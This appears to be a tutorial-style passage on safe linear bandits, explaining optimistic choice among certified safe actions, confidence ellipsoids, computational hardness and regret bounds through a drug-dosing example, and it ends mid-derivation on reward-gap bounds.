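# Optimistic choice among safe actions in linear bandits

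## The problem: earning reward while every action must be safe

In a *linear bandit*, a learner picks an action x in each of T rounds. The action is a list of d numbers, and its reward has expected value θᵀx, the sum of those numbers each multiplied by a weight. The learner does not know the weights θ and can learn about them only by acting. In a *safe* linear bandit, every action also carries a risk aᵀx, where a is a second unknown list of weights, and the learner must keep this risk at or below a known limit b in every round. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama, 2024) treats this as an online form of linear programming (maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints) in which both the objective and the constraints are unknown at the start.

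Optimistic choice among safe actions is one strategy for this problem. The learner keeps only the actions that would be safe under every value of a that is compatible with its data. It then picks the one with the highest best-case reward over the compatible values of θ.

The running example is drug dosing, which *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) uses to motivate the problem. A physician treats patients one after another with a combination of d drugs, and x lists the doses. The expected benefit is θᵀx. The expected toxicity, such as the drop in a liver-function score, is aᵀx, and b is the highest level that medical experts regard as safe. Patients differ, so each one gives only a noisy reading of both quantities. Linearity is a crude assumption because it means that doubling every dose doubles both benefit and harm and that the drugs do not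 interact. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) relaxes it a little for a single drug by assuming that benefit and toxicity follow a known rising dose-response curve, scaled by features of the patient.

### Reward, regret and the limit

The action set X holds every combination of doses that the physician could give. It includes the zero dose, it includes every scaled-down version of any action in it, and no action in it is longer than L (the length ‖x‖ is the usual Euclidean one). After choosing x_t in round t, the learner observes

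y_t = θᵀx_t + ε_t (benefit) and z_t = aᵀx_t + η_t (toxicity),

where ε_t and η_t are noise with mean zero. The second observation matters a great deal, because it lets the learner find out where the limit lies. Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, set the problem up in this way. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, had a slightly different model, in which the learner minimises a loss μᵀx subject to μᵀBx ≤ c, with B known and no separate reading of the constraint. Here rewards are always maximised, and their model translates as θ = −μ, a = Bᵀμ and b = c.

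Let x* be the best safe action, the one with the highest θᵀx among all x in X with aᵀx ≤ b. The *regret* after T rounds is the expected reward that the learner has given up by not playing x* throughout:

Reg_T = Σ θᵀ(x* − x_t), summed over t = 1, …, T.

A physician who gives every patient half the ideal dose loses the same amount each time, so the regret grows in proportion to T. If a learner improves enough to keep its regret below C√T for some constant C, its average loss per round is at most C/√T, which is C/10 after a hundred patients and C/100 after ten thousand. The average loss goes to zero whenever regret grows more slowly than T. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, treat this as the minimum that an algorithm should achieve.

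A learner with low regret can still be unacceptable, because an overdose can earn more than x* and so lower the regret. Safety must therefore be a separate requirement.

That requirement, aᵀx_t ≤ b for every t, is a *round-wise* constraint: it applies to each action separately. A budget constraint limits the total that the learner consumes over the run, and a baseline constraint requires the running total of reward to stay close to what a known standard policy would have earned. Limits on totals are fine for managing a stock of supplies, but Chen and colleagues explain why they are unsuitable for patients. A learner can give very safe, ineffective treatments first and then effective, dangerous ones while keeping the total within the limit. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) studies a milder round-wise version, where the learner chooses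 a distribution, draws its action from it at random, and must keep the average toxicity under that distribution within the limit.

The limit applies to *expected* toxicity. An individual patient can still react worse than aᵀx predicts, so a dose right at the limit will often lead to actual toxicity above it. Dragazis and Pacchiano object to this and instead require actual toxicity to stay below the limit with a chosen probability in each round. In their model, a higher dose also makes the outcome more variable, so the learner has to leave an extra margin that grows with the dose. Most of the theory uses the limit on expected toxicity.

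### Estimating benefit and toxicity

At the start of round t the learner has t − 1 past actions with a noisy benefit and a noisy toxicity for each. It fits θ and a by ridge regression, which means choosing the vector that minimises the sum of squared prediction errors plus a penalty of λ times the vector's squared length. With all sums running over past rounds s < t, the solutions are

θ̂_t = V_t⁻¹ Σ y_s x_s and â_t = V_t⁻¹ Σ z_s x_s, where V_t = λI + Σ x_s x_sᵀ.

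V_t is the *Gram matrix*, and I is the identity matrix. For any unit vector u, uᵀV_t u equals λ plus the sum of (uᵀx_s)² over past rounds, so V_t records how much the learner has dosed in each direction. The λ keeps V_t invertible even when the learner has never tried some of the drugs.

An estimate on its own gives no safety. The learner also needs to know how wrong it can be, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues supply the standard answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true a lies in the *confidence ellipsoid*

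{v : √((v − â_t)ᵀV_t(v − â_t)) ≤ β_t}, with β_t = R√(d log((1 + tL²/λ)/δ)) + √λ·S,

in all rounds at once. R is the scale of the noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. The number of drugs is d, and δ is the probability of failure that the learner accepts. L is the bound on the length of an action, λ is the ridge penalty, and S is a known bound on the lengths of θ and a. (Only t − 1 observations exist at the start of round t, so the t in the formula is one more than necessary and makes the ellipsoid very slightly too big, which does no harm.)

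The two terms of β_t come from two sources of error. Putting the model for z_s into the formula for â_t gives

â_t − a = V_t⁻¹ Σ η_s x_s − λV_t⁻¹a.

The last piece is the bias from the penalty, which pulls every estimate towards zero. The size of this bias in the norm that defines the ellipsoid is λ√(aᵀV_t⁻¹a), which is at most √λ·S because every eigenvalue of V_t is at least λ.

The other piece is accumulated noise, which is harder to handle because the learner uses earlier readings to pick each dose. The actions therefore depend on past noise, and the textbook formulas for a fixed experimental design do not apply. According to Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, several earlier papers made mistakes here. Their own inequality allows actions to depend on the past in any way, and it bounds the noise piece by R√(2 log(D/δ)), where D is the square root of det V_t / det(λI). The ratio of determinants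 is at most (1 + tL²/(dλ))^d, which yields the first term of β_t in two or more dimensions.

The statement holds for all rounds at once, so it suits a constraint that must never be violated. The learner needs one ellipsoid for θ and another for a. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) replaces δ with δ/2 in each, so that with probability at least 1 − δ, both ellipsoids contain their parameters in every round.

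The ellipsoid is long in the directions that the learner has not explored. Its half-axis along an eigenvector of V_t is β_t divided by the square root of the eigenvalue, which is small in directions where the learner has given little of the drug. Suppose there are two drugs, with λ = 1, L = 1, S = 1 and R = 0.1, and that 396 patients have received drug one at dose 0.5 and nobody has received drug two. The first diagonal entry of V_t is 1 + 396 × 0.25 = 100, the second is 1, and the off-diagonal entries are zero. With δ/2 = 0.05, the radius β_t is about 1.42. The half-axis is therefore 0.14 for drug one and 1.42 for drug two, ten times as long.

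For a particular action x, what counts is how far the predicted toxicity can be from the truth. The largest gap between vᵀx and â_tᵀx over all v in the ellipsoid is the *width*

w_t(x) = β_t√(xᵀV_t⁻¹x),

that is, β_t times the length of x in the norm of the inverse Gram matrix. The same width serves for the benefit, because both estimates rest on the same actions. β_t grows only like the square root of log t, while the entries of V_t can grow in proportion to t, so the width shrinks for doses that the learner keeps giving.

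### Two sets of safe actions

From the estimate and the width the learner can build two approximations to the set of actions that are really safe.

- The *certified safe set* holds every x in X with â_tᵀx + w_t(x) ≤ b.
- The *plausibly safe set* holds every x in X with â_tᵀx − w_t(x) ≤ b.

Moradipari and colleagues derive the first inequality by requiring vᵀx ≤ b for every v in the ellipsoid. The largest value of vᵀx over the ellipsoid is â_tᵀx + w_t(x). The smallest is â_tᵀx − w_t(x), so an action is plausibly safe when at least one v in the ellipsoid makes it safe.

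The true safe set lies between the two. As long as a is in its ellipsoid,

â_tᵀx − w_t(x) ≤ aᵀx ≤ â_tᵀx + w_t(x).

If x is certified, the right-hand side is at most b, so aᵀx ≤ b and x is safe. If x is safe, then aᵀx ≤ b, so the left-hand side is at most b and x is plausibly safe. A learner that plays only certified actions can therefore break the limit only if the ellipsoid misses a, which happens with small probability. A learner that plays plausibly safe actions may break it, and whether that is tolerable depends on how strictly the application needs the limit to hold. The best safe action x* is always plausibly safe but may well not be certified yet, which causes much of the difficulty of the subject.

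Having several safety limits, such as one for the liver and one for the heart, changes little. Each limit gets its own estimate and ellipsoid, and an action must pass the safety test for every limit.

### Where the first safe action comes from

Before the first patient there are no data, so a learner that knew nothing about a could not tell a safe dose from a lethal one. It needs some extra assumption. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), which surveys the options for safe exploration more generally, lists full advance knowledge of the constraint as the simplest and a fallback action that the learner knows to be safe as another common choice. Pacchiano and colleagues assume such a fallback, a known action x_0 whose risk is strictly below the limit. If the learner does not know how far below, it can estimate the slack by playing x_0 for a while.

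In the dosing problem the zero dose is safe whenever b is positive, but it is useless for learning: x = 0 adds nothing to V_t. A bound on the length of a solves this. Suppose the learner knows a number S_a with ‖a‖ ≤ S_a. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

aᵀx ≤ ‖a‖·‖x‖ ≤ S_a‖x‖,

so every action of length at most b/S_a is safe, whatever a may be. Amani and colleagues use a set of this kind to start their algorithm. If b/S_a is at least L, every action in X is safe, and what remains is an ordinary linear bandit.

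The argument needs b > 0. Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, require the expected reward itself to reach a threshold in every round. In the notation used here, a = −θ and b is minus the threshold. If the threshold is positive, the zero action is unsafe, so no ball around it is entirely safe. Khezeli and Bitar instead assume that the learner knows one safe action at the start.

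The bound S_a must also come from outside the mathematics. If the true toxicity per unit of dose exceeds S_a, the first patient may already be in danger. Chen and colleagues call the need for a sizeable region of known safe actions a strong assumption. It is perhaps less strong in drug trials, since they mention toxicity thresholds from model organisms as a source of known dose limits.

The norm bound stays useful after the first round. At the start, V_1 = λI and â_1 = 0, so the width of x is β_1‖x‖/√λ. This exceeds S‖x‖ because β_1 contains a noise term in addition to √λ·S. The test for the certified set is therefore stricter at first than the norm bound, and the algorithm of Hutchinson and colleagues accepts an action that passes either test.

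In the two-drug example, let b = 0.5, S_a = 1 and the true a = (0.3, 0.8). Both drugs start with a safe dose of 0.5. After the 396 patients, the estimated toxicity of a full dose of drug one is about 0.30 with a width of 0.14, so the learner can certify the full dose. For drug two, the estimate is still zero and the width for a full dose is 1.42. The ellipsoid certifies doses only up to 0.35, but the norm bound still allows 0.5. The true limit is 0.625, and every dose up to the maximum of 1 remains plausibly safe. Giving more of drug one will not change the allowance for drug two given alone, so the physician has to start giving drug two to raise it.

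## Choosing the action and the parameter together

At the start of round t the learner has a certified safe set and a confidence ellipsoid for the reward weights θ, written C_t from here on. The rule is to choose an action and a reward parameter in one step:

(x_t, θ̃_t) = the pair that maximises θᵀx over all certified actions x and all θ in C_t.

The learner then plays x_t. It uses the parameter θ̃_t only to rank the actions, and (x_t, θ̃_t) is the *optimistic pair*. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used this rule without a safety limit, choosing from the whole action set, and called it OFUL, for "optimism in the face of uncertainty" in linear bandits. Amani and colleagues restricted the choice to the certified set and named the result Safe-LUCB.

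The action x_t must satisfy the limit under *every* plausible a, while θ̃_t need only be *one* of the plausible values of θ. The safety requirement is stricter because underestimating toxicity would give a patient an overdose. If θ̃_t overestimates the benefit, the patient gets a safe dose that helps less than hoped, and the reading from that patient then lowers the estimate.

In the model of Amani and colleagues, a single unknown vector governs both reward and constraint. The learner may judge an action's reward by one value of the vector and its safety by another, although at most one of the two values can be correct. This asymmetry looks a little odd, but it does not make the chosen action less safe, because the safety test does not depend on which value the learner picks for the reward.

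### From a pair to a single score

Searching over pairs looks harder than searching over actions, but half of the search has an exact solution. Fix an action x and look for the θ in C_t that makes θᵀx largest. Write

θᵀx = θ̂_tᵀx + (θ − θ̂_t)ᵀx.

The first term does not depend on θ. For the second, insert V_t^(1/2)V_t^(−1/2), which is the identity, and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

(θ − θ̂_t)ᵀx = (V_t^(1/2)(θ − θ̂_t))ᵀ(V_t^(−1/2)x) ≤ β_t√(xᵀV_t⁻¹x) = w_t(x).

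The last step uses the definition of C_t, in which V_t^(1/2)(θ − θ̂_t) has length at most β_t. Equality holds when that vector has length exactly β_t and points the same way as V_t^(−1/2)x. The best parameter for x is therefore

θ̃(x) = θ̂_t + β_tV_t⁻¹x / √(xᵀV_t⁻¹x).

(For x = 0 the formula breaks down, but every θ then predicts a reward of zero.) With θ out of the way, the learner has to

maximise θ̂_tᵀx + w_t(x) over x in X, subject to â_tᵀx + w_t(x) ≤ b.

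The optimistic action is the certified action with the highest estimated reward plus width. Zhang, Hadiji and Combes (2025) prove in *Tractable Instances of Bilinear Maximization* that an action x solves this one-variable problem exactly when the pair (x, θ̃(x)) solves the two-variable problem.

The same width appears twice, as a bonus for the action in the objective and as a penalty in the constraint.

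### Why the bonus favours informative actions

The learner also learns most from the actions with the largest widths. Let q = xᵀV_t⁻¹x. Playing x adds xxᵀ to the Gram matrix, which changes q to q/(1 + q). This halves q if it was 1, but reduces it by only about one per cent if it was 0.01.

A learner that relied on the estimates alone could get stuck. If a good drug gets a few unlucky readings early on and looks worse than it is, the learner stops giving it and never collects the readings that would correct the estimate. In an ordinary linear bandit, the bonus keeps this from going on forever. The widths of the doses that the learner keeps giving shrink towards zero while the width of the neglected drug does not, so eventually the neglected drug either has the highest score or really is worse. A safety limit complicates this, as an example with two drugs shows.

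### Two drugs worked through

Suppose the physician gives only one drug at a time. The available actions are s·e₁ and s·e₂, where e₁ = (1, 0) is a full dose of drug one, e₂ = (0, 1) is a full dose of drug two, and the scale s is between 0 and 1. The current estimates are θ̂ = (0.6, 0.5) for benefit and â = (0.5, 0.5) for toxicity. The limit is b = 0.5, the radius β is 1, and V = diag(100, 4), so the learner has much more experience with drug one.

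The width of a full dose is √(1/100) = 0.1 for drug one and √(1/4) = 0.5 for drug two. A dose of scale s has s times the width of the full dose, so drug one passes the safety test when 0.5s + 0.1s ≤ 0.5, and drug two when 0.5s + 0.5s ≤ 0.5.

| | Drug one | Drug two |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated benefit of a full dose | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Width of a full dose | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Optimistic benefit of a full dose | 0.7 | 1.0 |
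| Largest certified dose | 0.833 | 0.5 |
| Optimistic benefit at that dose | 0.583 | 0.5 |

For both drugs, the optimistic benefit rises with the dose, so the learner only needs to compare the largest certified doses. It gives 0.833 of drug one, and the parameter for this choice is θ̃ = (0.7, 0.5).

Without the safety limit, it would have chosen a full dose of drug two instead. That dose has a lower estimated benefit than a full dose of drug one, but its optimistic benefit is higher, at 1.0 against 0.7. It is also more informative. Giving it to one patient would cut drug two's width from 0.5 to about 0.45, while a full dose of drug one would cut drug one's width only from 0.1 to 0.0995.

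A little algebra explains the reversal. At the edge of the certified set the safety test holds with equality, so w(x) = b − âᵀx. Putting this into the score gives

θ̂ᵀx + w(x) = b + (θ̂ − â)ᵀx,

and the width has dropped out. For drug two, estimated benefit and estimated toxicity are equal, so its score at the edge is 0.5 whatever its width. If the width of a full dose were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the learner could certify a dose of 0.714, and the score would still be 0.7 × 0.714 = 0.5. Uncertainty raises the promised benefit per unit of drug two and lowers the permitted dose, and here the two effects cancel exactly. Drug one wins on its estimates, by 0.1 × 0.833.

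The rule can therefore stop favouring informative actions just where the safety limit binds, and a learner that follows it from the first patient may keep choosing drug one for a very long time.

The example also shows why the learner has to choose the action and the parameter together. The highest plausible benefit is 0.7 for drug one and 1.0 for drug two, but the parameter (0.7, 1.0) is outside the ellipsoid. Its squared distance from the estimate, in the norm of V, is 100 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.5² = 2, and the maximum within the ellipsoid is 1. The most optimistic θ therefore depends on the action, so the learner cannot choose θ first.

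### What makes the problem hard to compute

When the physician has a fixed list of dose combinations, the rule is easy to carry out. For each combination, the learner adds the width to the estimated toxicity, discards the combination if the sum exceeds b, and otherwise adds the width to the estimated benefit. This takes roughly d² operations per combination.

With a continuous range of doses there are infinitely many candidates, so the learner needs an optimisation method. The safety test is a *second-order cone constraint*, which requires a multiple of the length of V_t^(−1/2)x to be at most b − â_tᵀx. The width of an average of two actions is at most the average of their widths, so any average of two certified actions also passes the test. If X is convex, the certified set is therefore convex, and standard software can quickly maximise a linear function over it.

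The bonus makes the problem difficult because it makes the objective convex, or upward-curving, and a convex function can have many separate local maxima on the edge of the region. In the two-drug example, suppose we ignore toxicity and the physician splits one unit of dose between the drugs. Giving only drug one scores 0.700, moving a tenth of the dose to drug two lowers the score to 0.693, and giving only drug two scores 1.0. A search that starts at drug one and takes small uphill steps therefore stays there. Alternating between optimizing the parameter and the action also fails, because the best parameter for drug one is (0.7, 0.5), and the best action under that parameter is drug one.

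A convex function on a polytope (a region with flat faces) reaches its maximum at a corner. Zhang and colleagues point out that, when there is no safety limit, the problem can therefore be solved by checking every corner, which takes about d² operations per corner. This is practical when there are few corners, but if each of 30 drugs can range independently between zero and a maximum dose, there are 2³⁰ corners, more than a billion. The safety test can also give the certified set a curved boundary, and then checking a finite list of corners is not enough.

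Dani, Hayes and Kakade (2008), in *Stochastic Linear Optimization Under Bandit Feedback*, warned that the exact rule may be intractable on a polytope. Later papers, among them *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback* (2024), cite them for the stronger claim that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in d unless P = NP. The 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues proves such a result for a specific family of sets that includes the cube, in which every coordinate ranges independently between −1 and 1. Even with the estimate θ̂_t at zero, finding the action with the largest width in the cube is at least as hard as splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, which is NP-hard. The safe version is at least as hard as the ordinary problem, because a high enough limit b certifies every action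 and leaves the ordinary problem.

Zhang and colleagues show that accepting an approximate answer, such as one that reaches 95 per cent of the best score in every round, can ruin the regret guarantee. Suppose that the only doses are 0.95 and 1, and that the true benefit of a full dose is 1. A solver with a 95 per cent guarantee may return the dose 0.95 every time, so the learner loses 0.05 with every patient. For regret of order √T, the permitted shortfall has to shrink like 1/√T, so with ten thousand patients it must be of the order of one per cent. They show that some approximate solvers fail in this way, but not that all do. They also show that for some sets, including the cube, even reaching a certain fixed fraction of the best score is NP-hard.

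Choosing the action and parameter together is easy for some action sets X. If X is a ball of radius one, the best action for a given θ points along θ and earns ‖θ‖, so the learner only needs the longest vector in C_t. Zhang, Yang and colleagues turn that search into a convex problem in *Online Stochastic Linear Optimization under One-bit Feedback* (2015). When X is an ellipsoid centred at zero, Zhang, Hadiji and Combes give two fast algorithms and report solving problems with a thousand dimensions or more. Neither approach applies directly to the safe problem, because the safety test removes part of the ball or ellipsoid.

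### Replacing the ellipsoid by a polytope

The usual solution is to replace the ellipsoid C_t with a larger set that has corners. Dani and colleagues proposed this for the ordinary linear bandit, and Amani and colleagues adapted it to the safe one. Let u = V_t^(1/2)(θ − θ̂_t). The ellipsoid consists of every θ for which u has Euclidean length at most β_t. The larger set consists of every θ for which the absolute values of the entries of u sum to at most √d·β_t. For any vector, this sum is at most √d times the Euclidean length, so the larger set contains the whole ellipsoid and therefore contains the true θ with at least the same probability.

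The new set is a polytope with only 2d corners,

θ̂_t ± √d·β_tV_t^(−1/2)e_i, for i = 1, …, d,

where e_i is a full dose of drug i alone. For any fixed action, θᵀx is linear in θ and so is largest at one of these corners. The learner can therefore

1. take one corner θ and find the certified action that maximises θᵀx, which is a linear objective over a convex set;
2. repeat this for the other 2d − 1 corners;
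3. play the action with the highest value among the 2d answers.

With 30 drugs this means 60 manageable problems instead of a search over a billion corners. (Amani and colleagues call the 2d problems quadratic programs, but the norm in the safety test makes them cone programs. Standard software handles both.)

In the two-drug example, √d·β is 1.414, and the four corners are (0.741, 0.5), (0.459, 0.5), (0.6, 1.207) and (0.6, −0.207). With the certified doses unchanged, the highest value is 0.741 × 0.833 = 0.618 for drug one and 1.207 × 0.5 = 0.604 for drug two. Drug one still has the higher value, but the margin is small because the larger set gives the less familiar drug a larger bonus.

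That example enlarges the set for θ only. The safety test can keep the original ellipsoid because it is already convex. Amani and colleagues also use the larger radius in the safety test, which keeps the learner safe but makes it more cautious than necessary. In the example, this would lower the certified doses to 0.780 and 0.414.

The relaxation increases the regret bound by a factor of √d, because √d·β_t replaces β_t. That factor is 2 with four drugs and 10 with a hundred. The actual regret may increase by less than the bound does. Amani and colleagues ran their simulations with the relaxed rule, so their curves are only indirect evidence about the exact one.

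The learner can also reduce computation by solving the hard problem less often. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues recompute θ̃ only when the determinant of the Gram matrix has grown by a chosen factor 1 + C since the last recomputation. Until then, the learner plays the best action for the old θ̃. The determinant grows at most polynomially in t, so the number of recomputations grows only like log T. With two drugs, λ = 1, L = 1 and C = 1, ten thousand rounds need at most 25 recomputations. The main term of the regret bound rises by a factor of √(1 + C), about 1.4 here. In their experiment, this variant had similar regret with about 350 times less computation, but there was no safety limit. With one, the certified set can grow between recomputations and take in an action whose reward the old θ̃ underestimates, so the same bound would need a further argument to cover a safe learner.

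### Rewards that are not linear

The joint choice does not depend on the reward being linear. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set*, let each action produce a vector of n responses, Θx plus noise, where Θ is an unknown matrix with n rows. The reward is f(Θx) for a known function f, and the responses Θx must lie in a known safety set E. The learner certifies x if Θx lies in E for every plausible Θ, and then picks

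(x_t, Θ̃_t) = the pair that maximises f(Θx) over all certified actions x and all plausible Θ.

The dosing problem is the case with two rows, θᵀ and aᵀ. Here f returns the benefit and ignores the toxicity, and E contains the responses whose toxicity is at most b. Both responses also need outer bounds, because E has to be bounded. A physician could instead aim for a target blood pressure, with f falling on either side of the target, or could subtract a penalty for toxicity that is within the limit but unpleasant. E may have almost any shape. Hutchinson and colleagues mention power grids, where the physical limits on the flow of electricity are neither linear nor convex.

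Estimates and widths still apply in this setting. Each row of Θ has its own ellipsoid, with the same Gram matrix and the same radius, so each response can lie anywhere within w_t(x) of its estimate, independently of the others. The plausible responses to x therefore fill a box centred on Θ̂_tx with sides of length 2w_t(x). An action is certified when its whole box lies inside E, and its optimistic reward is the highest value of f in the box. In the linear case, that value is at the upper end of the benefit range, so the optimistic reward is again the estimated reward plus the width.

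The linear problem is already computationally hard, and a general f adds local maxima. Hutchinson and colleagues assume that f cannot change abruptly, and they run the rule only after a period of random safe actions. This yields regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, when the set of achievable safe responses is convex.

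## Why regret grows slowly when the safe actions are known

Suppose earlier trials have established how toxic each drug is, so the physician knows a and is uncertain only about the benefit weights θ. The learner then knows the set K of all actions with aᵀx ≤ b before the first patient arrives, so it needs no certified set. It chooses the optimistic pair (x_t, θ̃_t) by maximising θᵀx over x in K and θ in C_t. This is an ordinary linear bandit with K as its action set, and its regret grows no faster than d√T log T. Much of the theory of safe linear bandits reuses the proof of this bound and repairs the one step that fails when the learner does not know K.

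### The proof in five steps

Step 1 is that the true θ lies in C_t in every round, with probability at least 1 − δ. The radius β_t guarantees this, and Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, prove it with a betting argument. Take the noise scale R to be 1, fix any vector u, and let

M_t(u) = exp(Σ [ε_s uᵀx_s − ½(uᵀx_s)²]), summed over past rounds s < t.

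Each round multiplies M_t(u) by one more factor. The learner picks x_s before the noise ε_s occurs, and the noise has tails no heavier than a standard Gaussian's, so the factor is at most 1 on average, whatever x_s is. M_t(u) therefore behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays games that are fair or unfavorable. Its average never exceeds 1, even if the learner uses earlier results to choose each x_s.

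The next move is to average M_t(u) over vectors u drawn from a Gaussian distribution with covariance I/λ. The average has an exact formula,

√(det(λI) / det V_t) · exp(½ g_tᵀV_t⁻¹g_t), where g_t = Σ ε_s x_s,

and its mean is still at most 1. A non-negative quantity with mean at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ, which is Markov's inequality. Taking logarithms turns this into the bound on accumulated noise inside β_t. To cover all rounds at once, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues apply the same inequality at the first round in which the bound fails, if there is one.

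Step 2 compares the optimistic pair with the truth. The best safe action x* is in K and θ is in C_t, so the learner had the pair (x*, θ) among its candidates. The pair it chose scores at least as high:

θ̃_tᵀx_t ≥ θᵀx*.

The reward the learner predicts for the dose it gives is never below the true reward of the best safe dose, x*. This is the only step that needs x* to be available. If the learner must still learn which actions are safe, x* may not yet be certified as safe, and the inequality can fail.

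For step 3, subtract θᵀx_t from both sides. The loss in round t satisfies

θᵀ(x* − x_t) ≤ (θ̃_t − θ)ᵀx_t ≤ 2w_t(x_t).

The second inequality holds because θ̃_t and θ both lie in the ellipsoid, so the benefit of x_t under each is within one width of the estimate. x* does not appear on the right side. The loss is at most twice the uncertainty about the dose the patient received, so whenever the loss is large, that dose was very uncertain and the learner gains a lot of information from its outcome. A learner that played the action with the highest estimated reward would get the weaker bound w_t(x*) + w_t(x_t), which can stay large if the learner never tries x*.

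Step 4 shows that the widths cannot stay large for long. Write q_t = x_tᵀV_t⁻¹x_t, so that w_t(x_t) = β_t√q_t. Adding x_tx_tᵀ to the Gram matrix multiplies its determinant by exactly 1 + q_t:

det V_{t+1} = det V_t · (1 + q_t).

To see why, let z = V_t^(−1/2)x_t and write V_{t+1} = V_t^(1/2)(I + zzᵀ)V_t^(1/2). The matrix I + zzᵀ stretches vectors along z by the factor 1 + ‖z‖² = 1 + q_t and leaves vectors perpendicular to z unchanged, so each round multiplies the determinant by 1 + q_t. After T rounds the determinant is λ^d times the product of these factors.

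The determinant also has a ceiling. It is the product of the d eigenvalues of V_{T+1}, and these add up to at most λd + TL², because each action adds at most L² to the sum. For a fixed sum the product is largest when all eigenvalues are equal, so det V_{T+1} ≤ (λ + TL²/d)^d. Taking logarithms gives

Σ log(1 + q_t) ≤ d log(1 + TL²/(λd)).

If λ ≥ L², every q_t is at most 1, and for numbers between 0 and 1 the inequality q ≤ 2 log(1 + q) holds. Hence

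Σ q_t ≤ 2d log(1 + TL²/(λd)).

This is the *elliptical potential lemma*. For a smaller λ, the same bound holds with q_t capped at 1, which is enough because the regret in any one round is bounded. With five drugs, ten thousand patients and λ = L = 1, the right-hand side is 76, so at most 760 patients can receive a combination with q_t of 0.1 or more. According to Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, most of the argument is already in Dani and colleagues' 2008 paper, and the idea goes back at least to work by Lai and colleagues in 1979.

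Step 5 turns a bound on the sum of squares into a bound on the sum. Since β_t never decreases, the regret is at most 2β_T Σ√q_t, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality Σ√q_t ≤ √(T Σ q_t). Therefore

Reg_T ≤ 2β_T √(2dT log(1 + TL²/(λd))).

The radius β_T is of order √(d log T) and the root is of order √(dT log T), so their product is of order d√T log T. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, because only step 1 is probabilistic.

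### How much the bound promises

Suppose there are five drugs, the noise scale R, the bounds S and L and the penalty λ are all 1, and δ = 0.05. For ten thousand patients, β_T is 8.81 and the square root in the bound is 872, so the regret is at most about 15,400. Every expected benefit lies between −1 and 1, so no learner can lose more than 2 per patient, which gives a trivial bound of 20,000. The regret bound improves on this by less than a quarter, and below about 5,100 patients it is worse than the trivial bound.

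At a million patients, the regret bound is about 225,000, compared with the trivial bound of 2,000,000. That is 0.22 per patient instead of 2. The number of patients has grown by a factor of 100, but the bound has grown by a factor of only 14.6. The √T term contributes a factor of 10, and the logarithms contribute the remaining factor of 1.46.

The figure of 15,400 is an upper bound, and the actual regret may be much lower. The bound grows with the learner's uncertainty even when that uncertainty does no harm. Suppose a learner happens to play x* from the first patient on, and x* has length 1. Its regret is zero, but q_t is 1/t in round t, so the sum of √q_t over ten thousand rounds is about 199, and the first inequality in step 5 gives a bound of about 3,500. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality loosens the bound further unless all the widths are equal.

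The bound also depends on the assumed noise. A noise scale of 1 is severe when benefits lie between −1 and 1. With R = 0.1, the bound for ten thousand patients drops to about 3,100. So the theorem is useful mainly for showing that the average loss goes to zero at a rate of roughly d/√T, for every θ and every known safe set within the stated bounds. A simulation is a better guide to the regret to expect in one particular trial.

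### Why no learner can do much better

The rate is close to the best possible, as a simple construction shows. Let K be the cube whose coordinates all lie between −1 and 1 (each could be a departure from a standard dose), and let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation 1. Suppose each weight θ_i is either 1/√T or −1/√T, and the learner does not know which.

The best action matches every coordinate to the sign of its weight. Each wrong sign reduces the expected reward by 2/√T per round. But flipping the sign of one weight shifts the expected reading by at most 2/√T, which is tiny compared with noise of size 1. Even if the learner combines all T readings in the best way, the shift is at most two standard deviations, so any algorithm has a chance of misjudging each sign that does not shrink as T or d grows. Its expected loss is therefore at least a constant times d coordinates times T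 rounds times 1/√T, which is d√T.

Amani and colleagues cite the paper by Dani and colleagues and *Linearly Parameterized Bandits* by Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2010) for lower bounds on regret in bandits without safety limits. These bounds also apply to safe bandits, because the ordinary problem is a special case of the safe one.

The remaining gap between d√T and d√T log T is a factor of log T. Part of it is hard to avoid with this proof because, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out, any general bound on the accumulated noise must contain a log t factor inside the square root.

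Regret grows more slowly with d when the physician chooses from a short list. In *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2011) study a problem with K actions per round (here K is a number, not the safe set), each described by d features. They prove an upper bound of order √(dT), apart from logarithmic factors, and a lower bound of order √(dT). This is consistent with the cube construction because the upper bound also contains a power of log K. The cube has 2^d corners, so log K is proportional to d and the advantage disappears.

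### Corners and a gap in reward

Regret can grow far more slowly than √T when K is a polytope. This is a natural case, because cutting a polytope of possible doses with a known limit aᵀx ≤ b leaves another polytope.

The optimistic score θ̂_tᵀx + w_t(x) is convex, so the learner can always choose one of the finitely many corners of the polytope K. Let Δ be the *reward gap*, the difference in expected reward between the best corner and the next best one. Suppose two drugs have toxicities 0.3 and 0.8 and benefits 0.6 and 0.5, each dose can range from 0 to 1, and the toxicity limit is 0.5. The corners of K are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.25) and (0, 0.625), where the first number is the dose of drug one. The best corner is (1, 0.25), which earns 0.725, and the next best is (1, 0), which earns 0.6, so the gap is 0.125.

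In every round, the learner either plays a best corner and loses nothing, or plays another corner and loses at least Δ. Call the loss r_t. In both cases r_t ≤ r_t²/Δ, and steps 3 and 4 already bound the sum of the squares:

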